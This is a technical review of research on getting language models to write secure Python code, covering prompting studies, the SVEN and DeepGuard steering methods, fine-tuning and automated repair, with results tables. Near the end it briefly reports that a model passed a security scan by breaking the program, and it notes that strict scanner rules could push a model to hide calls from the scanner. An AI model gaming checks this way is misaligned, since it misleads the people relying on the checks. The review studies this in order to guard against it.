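Models can often detect the flaws in their own code, so researchers have tried several ways of getting them to produce safer code. The easiest is to change the prompt. Others adjust the model itself or have it repair a program after writing it.

### Asking for secure code

Asking a language model for "secure Python code" should make it more likely to write careful code. Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested this in *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (2024) on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that are now mainly of historical interest. They gave each model the 150 task descriptions in LLMSecEval, worded in seven ways, and scanned the resulting Python programs with Bandit.

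The most elaborate method was Recursive Criticism and Improvement. The model writes a program, reviews it for security problems, and rewrites it using the review. These are the results for GPT-4:

| Prompt | All Bandit warnings | Labelled CWE-78 | Labelled CWE-94 | Average lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 109 | 20 | 54 | 17 |
| "Secure" added | 98 | 18 | 48 | 22 |
| Measures against the likely flaw listed | 87 | 20 | 26 | 28 |
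| Avoid the top CWE weaknesses | 67 | 25 | 22 | 27 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 80 | 22 | 26 | 22 |
| Act as a security expert | 98 | 21 | 42 | 19 |
| Review and rewrite | 38 | 20 | 3 | 40 |

Reviewing and rewriting the code cut the warnings per program by 65%, but the number of warnings labelled CWE-78 (command injection) stayed at 20. That number rose from 21 to 24 with GPT-3 and from 18 to 23 with GPT-3.5. CWE-78 was among the most frequent labels for all three models, and most prompts barely changed how often it appeared.

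Bandit labelled Flask applications running in debug mode as CWE-94 (code injection). The fall in CWE-94 came from switching off debug mode, not from changes to the use of `eval` or `exec`, and accounts for about 70% of the total improvement from reviewing and rewriting.

The CWE-78 figures are also hard to interpret. Tony and colleagues say these warnings often concerned either an executable run without its full path or a `subprocess.run` call with user input, but they don't say how many were of each kind. If they counted every warning that Bandit labels CWE-78, a generated program with an unsafe shell call would get two, and correctly rewriting the call to use an argument list would raise that to three. The 150 tasks cover 18 types of flaw, or about eight tasks each, so eight unsafe programs would produce 16 warnings and eight repaired ones 24. GPT-4's counts of 18 to 25 are therefore consistent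 with it having repaired most of its shell calls or almost none.

Many unsafe calls appear to have remained in the code. Tony and colleagues report that, with nearly every prompt, most programs for tasks that run a command with user-supplied data did too little to make the data safe. One task description asked for a program that runs `cat /etc/passwd | grep username`, which encourages the use of a shell pipeline even though Python can read the file without running any command. When asked for secure code, models sometimes wrote functions named `secure_ping()` that were no safer than before.

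One researcher read the programs for completeness and relevance, but nobody ran them to check that they worked. The researcher accepted 144 of the programs GPT-4 wrote with the ordinary prompt and 143 of those it had reviewed and rewritten. The rewritten programs were more than twice as long, which lowers warnings per line even if the number of warnings stays the same. For GPT-3, reviewing and rewriting cut warnings per line by 72% but warnings per program by only 25%. The differences between prompts were not statistically significant for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

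Later studies report larger gains. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) cites a 2025 test by Bruni and colleagues in which giving the model the role of a security expert cut flaws by up to 56%, and having it review and rewrite its code cut them by up to 68.7%. The expert role was one of the weakest prompts in the study by Tony and colleagues, so its effect seems to depend on the model and the wording. In a 2026 study by Kharma and colleagues, a prompt that combined measures against the likely flaw, general security rules and advice for the programming language cut flaws by 94.5% on LLMSecEval. These figures cover all types of flaw, and on tasks like these a rule against debug mode could produce much of the gain.

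That last prompt resembles a rules file, a set of standing instructions that a coding tool adds to every request. The user doesn't have to repeat the reminder, but the model can still ignore it. Results are less encouraging in tests that also require the code to work than in the scanner totals. In Kabanov's tests, a simple reminder helped only slightly on tasks in existing projects.

### Steering a frozen model

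SVEN, which He and Vechev published in 2023, adds a short series of trained hidden states, called a prefix, to a model without changing its weights. A hidden state is a set of numbers that the model stores for each token it reads and uses to choose the next one. The prefix goes before the first token, where there are normally no states, and influences everything the model writes. For CodeGen-2.7B, which has 2.7 billion parameters, the prefix takes up the space of eight tokens and adds about 0.1% to the number of parameters. Because the prefix doesn't correspond to any words, training can adjust its numbers freely.

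He and Vechev trained two prefixes, one for secure code and one for unsafe code, on 803 pairs of functions from before and after real security fixes. About a hundred pairs were Python fixes for command injection. Most of each function is the same in both versions, so SVEN marks each token with $m_t = 1$ if it belongs to the changed code and $m_t = 0$ otherwise. In the directory example, SVEN would mark the f-string and `shell=True` in the unsafe version and the argument list in the safe one. It would leave the line that reads `dirname` unmarked in both.

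Training then minimises three quantities. Here $c$ is the version being learned (secure or unsafe), $\neg c$ is the opposite, and $h_{<t}$ stands for the hidden states so far:

$$L_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_t m_t \log P(x_t \mid h_{<t}, c)$$

$$L_{\text{CT}} = -\sum_t m_t \log \frac{P(x_t \mid h_{<t}, c)}{P(x_t \mid h_{<t}, c) + P(x_t \mid h_{<t}, \neg c)}$$

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_t (1 - m_t)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid h_{<t}, c)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid h_{<t})\big)$$

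Minimising $L_{\text{LM}}$ makes the changed code more likely under the matching prefix, and minimising $L_{\text{CT}}$ makes it less likely under the opposite one. $L_{\text{KL}}$, which applies only to the unchanged code, measures how far the prefix has moved the model's probabilities from their original values. Keeping it small helps preserve the model's ability to program. For CodeGen-2.7B, the total loss was $L_{\text{LM}} + 4L_{\text{CT}} + 1.6L_{\text{KL}}$, and training took about an hour.

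Two Python tasks tested command injection. The table gives the number of secure programs out of all distinct, valid programs, averaged over ten runs of 25 attempts:

| Task | Original model | Secure prefix | Unsafe prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run `ls` on a directory named in a web request | 4.1 of 18.6 (22%) | 21.8 of 21.8 (100%) | 0.3 of 20.8 (1%) |
| Run a command to get a user's details | 1.8 of 22.1 (8%) | 19.0 of 20.3 (94%) | 1.8 of 23.3 (8%) |

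The secure prefix had a much larger effect on command injection than any prompt in the 2024 study. Across all 18 tasks, it raised the security rate from 59.1% to 92.3%. These rates come from CodeQL's analysis, and nobody tested whether the programs worked.

He and Vechev used a separate set of problems, HumanEval, to test whether their method made the model worse at writing working code. The share of problems that CodeGen-2.7B solved on its first attempt fell from 14.0% to 11.7%. With 100 attempts per problem, the share fell only from 41.6% to 41.0%.

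The original model already wrote some safe `ls` calls, so SVEN didn't introduce them. SVEN's training pairs contained no call to `yaml.safe_load`, but the secure prefix still made the model more likely to use it, perhaps because the pairs included other functions whose names began with `safe_`. The model must have learned `yaml.safe_load` during its original training. By contrast, a comment saying that the code was secure had no effect on CodeGen-2.7B's security rate.

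SVEN did not help with every flaw. It had no training pairs for code injection, and on the one task in which a program executes outside data, the secure prefix left the security rate roughly unchanged. The large gains on command injection may therefore depend on training the prefix on about a hundred examples of that repair.

### Combining several layers

Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect vulnerable code from the hidden states of each layer in five newer models. A model passes each token through a stack of layers and uses the last layer's output to predict the next token. In Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the classifier's confidence peaked at 0.89 in layer 9 of 36 and fell to 0.33 in the last layer. Confidence also fell towards the end in three of the other four models.

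DeepGuard, their method, therefore uses the last four layers instead of only the last. For each token it computes a weighted combination of the hidden states $h_i$:

$$h_{\text{agg}} = \sum_i \alpha_i W_V h_i, \qquad \alpha_i \propto \exp\left(\frac{(W_Q \bar h)\cdot(W_K h_i)}{\sqrt{D}}\right)$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average of the four states, $D$ is their length, and the matrices $W$ are learned. The weights $\alpha_i$ let DeepGuard rely on different layers for different tokens. A small network turns the result into a score from 0 (vulnerable) to 1 (secure). Training raises the average score of the secure version in each pair above that of the vulnerable one. It also adjusts the code model to favour secure examples while keeping its behaviour close to the original.

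During training, DeepGuard also builds a list $T$ that gives each token a value between −1 and 1, depending on whether it appears more in secure or vulnerable examples. When a user sends a prompt, DeepGuard computes its average security score $\bar s$ and adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, the raw score behind its probability:

$$b = (1 - \bar s)\,\frac{T}{\max |T|}$$

For example, `os` has a value of −0.45 and `subprocess` has 0.75. If the prompt's score is 0, the difference of 1.2 multiplies the odds of `subprocess` over `os` by $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3, so an even choice becomes 77% to 23%. A call with a probability of one in a thousand would still be rare, so this kind of steering also depends on the model already being fairly likely to write safe code. The list is crude because `subprocess` gets its bonus even when `shell=True` follows.

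Huang and colleagues compared DeepGuard with other methods on 18 tasks, each with a functional test and a CodeQL check. CodeGuard+ restricts what the model can write during generation. The table gives the share of programs that both worked and were secure:

| Model | Original | Safety instruction | SVEN | CodeGuard+ | DeepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 70% | 62% | 70% | 71% | 81% |
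| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 62% | 70% | 61% | 70% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57% | 59% | 61% | 76% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 69% | 65% | 68% | 76% | 70% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 62% | 74% | 74% | 64% | 81% |

DeepGuard has the highest average, 75%, but CodeGuard+ scores higher on both DeepSeek models. SVEN averages 67%, three points above the original models and one point above a plain safety instruction. Its large gains on CodeGen did not carry over to these newer models in a test that also required the code to work.

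Only two of the 18 tasks concern command injection, so these averages mostly reflect other flaws. In the published command injection example, the original model built a shell string, while DeepGuard wrote the list `['ls', dirname]`. DeepGuard had lowered the probability of the `f` that begins an f-string and raised the probability of the bracket that closes a list.

Using four layers instead of one raised Seed-Coder-8B's joint score from 74% to 81%. This is weaker evidence for using several layers than it appears, because in four of the five models the last four layers don't include the one where the classifier was most confident. Most of the benefit may come from the token list. With the list switched off, Seed-Coder-8B's joint score fell to 61.5%, about the same as the original model's 61.8%, so the extra training alone did not improve this model's joint score.

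On the 18 tasks, the token list hardly changed the share of programs that worked, but models using it solved fewer HumanEval problems. Seed-Coder-8B solved 72.1% with the list and 79.6% without it, and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B solved 24.5% with the list, compared with 34.8% for the original model. The list penalises `format`, for example, which is risky in a shell command but normal in a program that prints a table. A user can switch the steering off for ordinary work, but on Seed-Coder-8B that would also remove the security gain.

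SVEN and DeepGuard both need access to a model's hidden states. People can use them on models with downloadable weights, but only the companies that run closed models such as Claude or GPT could apply them to those models.

### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) compared further training with three kinds of prompt, using ten tasks in each of four languages. The Python versions come from the 2023 Copilot replication, so the one command injection task is presumably the ping task again. The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, all from 2025.

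One prompt included the model's own insecure code and an instruction not to write anything similar. Another listed security practices, such as validating input and preventing cross-site scripting, but did not mention shell commands. For the third, the model wrote its own instructions for secure coding, which the researchers then added to each task.

Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked best, outperforming the prompt with instructions written by the model by about 80% on average. The improvement was greater in Python than in the other languages, and SQL injection was the easiest flaw to remove. Some fixes introduced new flaws, often in code the model had added to validate input.

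The comparison strongly favours fine-tuning, because the training examples were secure solutions to the same ten tasks used in the test. A model that has seen several safe answers to the ping task can repeat one without learning to avoid command injection elsewhere. The researchers also used CodeQL both to check the training examples and to score the results. A fairer test would hold back some tasks from training, as Huang and colleagues did with four types of flaw. It would also run the programs, since CodeQL can't show how many of the safer ones still worked.

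### Repairing code after the model writes it

Repairing a program gives a model something concrete to work on, but it can introduce new mistakes. Surikov built an automatic repair system and tested it on four of Anthropic's Claude models, using 26 LLMSecEval tasks, three of them on command injection. A model writes a Python program, which the scanners CodeQL and Bandit check while a second copy of the model reviews it. The system adds background to the review, such as known attack techniques and advice on safe Python. The first copy then uses the review and background to rewrite the program, and the scanners check the result. In one version, the first copy also sees the scanners' original findings.

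| Average per program | Findings in first draft | After repair | After repair with scanner findings | New findings in the last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 1.04 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.44 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| All four | 1.34 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.27 |

Repair reduced the number of findings by 42%, or by 57% when the model received the scanners' findings. The last column, calculated from Surikov's totals, counts findings of a type absent from the first draft. These made up almost half of the findings that remained after repair with the scanners' findings. Between 15% and 22% of repairs added at least one, depending on the model and the version of the system.

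Opus 4.8 improved by only 9% without the scanners' help. Surikov attributes this to its cleaner first drafts, but the new findings introduced by its repairs also help explain it. The repairs removed about 0.33 findings per program but added 0.26, which cancelled most of the benefit.

This way of scoring works badly for command injection. The system counts all warnings equally, whatever their severity, and merges those with the same CWE number on the same line. A program with an unsafe shell string therefore has two CWE-78 findings, and it still has two after the string is correctly replaced with an argument list. It can pass only if it stops using `subprocess` altogether. The same problem may have affected the test of Copilot Chat's repairs. Surikov gives no breakdown by type of flaw.

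Surikov also did not test whether the repaired programs worked, and a model can pass a scan by breaking the program, as one did in Lunghi and colleagues' experiment. Kabanov's tests did require working code, so the large gain in those tests from a security review after the code was written is better evidence that repair can help.

Running the repair again doesn't guarantee further progress. If each round removes a share $r$ of the existing findings and adds $a$ new ones per program, the average after round $k+1$ is

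$$n_{k+1} = (1 - r)\,n_k + a$$

and repeated rounds bring it towards $a/r$, not towards zero. With scanner findings, the Claude models removed about 77% of the original findings and added 0.27. If later rounds behaved the same way, the average would go from 1.34 to 0.58, then to 0.40, and settle near 0.35. A set of programs that started with no findings would rise towards the same level, so repeatedly asking a model to improve secure code could make it worse. The 2024 prompting study has an extreme case, in which a GPT-3 program had eight warnings after one round of review and rewriting, more than any other program in the study. Keeping a new version only if it passes both the functional and the security tests prevents much of this damage.

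### A rule for subprocess, eval and exec

A general request for security doesn't specify what to change, so the model may rename a function or add error handling. SVEN's results suggest that examples of the exact replacement help. A prompt or rules file can name the replacement for an unsafe call, and a scanner can then look for the unsafe form.

| What to look for | What to ask for | What can still go wrong |
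|---|---|---|
| `os.system`, or `shell=True` with a command that isn't constant | An argument list with a fixed program name, and `--` before user values if the program supports it | The user names a file they shouldn't reach |
| `eval` on data | `int`, `float`, `ast.literal_eval` or a JSON parser | Very large input exhausts the program's memory |
| `exec` on text from outside | A fixed set of permitted operations, or a separate container if the program must run code | The code misuses whatever the container can reach |

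The support for this rule is indirect. When Tony and colleagues listed measures against the likely flaw, GPT-4's CWE-78 count didn't change, although that count couldn't have shown a successful repair. But the rule takes little effort to follow, and a programmer can quickly see whether the code follows it.

The scanner should block only the forms in the first column. Requiring zero Bandit warnings would reject every program that imports `subprocess` and encourage the model to remove a safe call or hide it from the scanner. The functional tests should run again after each repair. If a command includes user input, one security test should pass a value containing a semicolon and check that the program treats it as plain text.

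Even a well-chosen scanner will miss some injection flaws. CodeQL may not report a helper function whose caller is outside the code it analyzes, and a search for `shell=True` will miss an argument list that lets the user choose the program. According to Surikov, static analysis also misses logic errors, authentication flaws and race conditions, in which the result depends on the timing of two operations. A web application might delete files with a safe argument list but never check whether the user is allowed to delete them.
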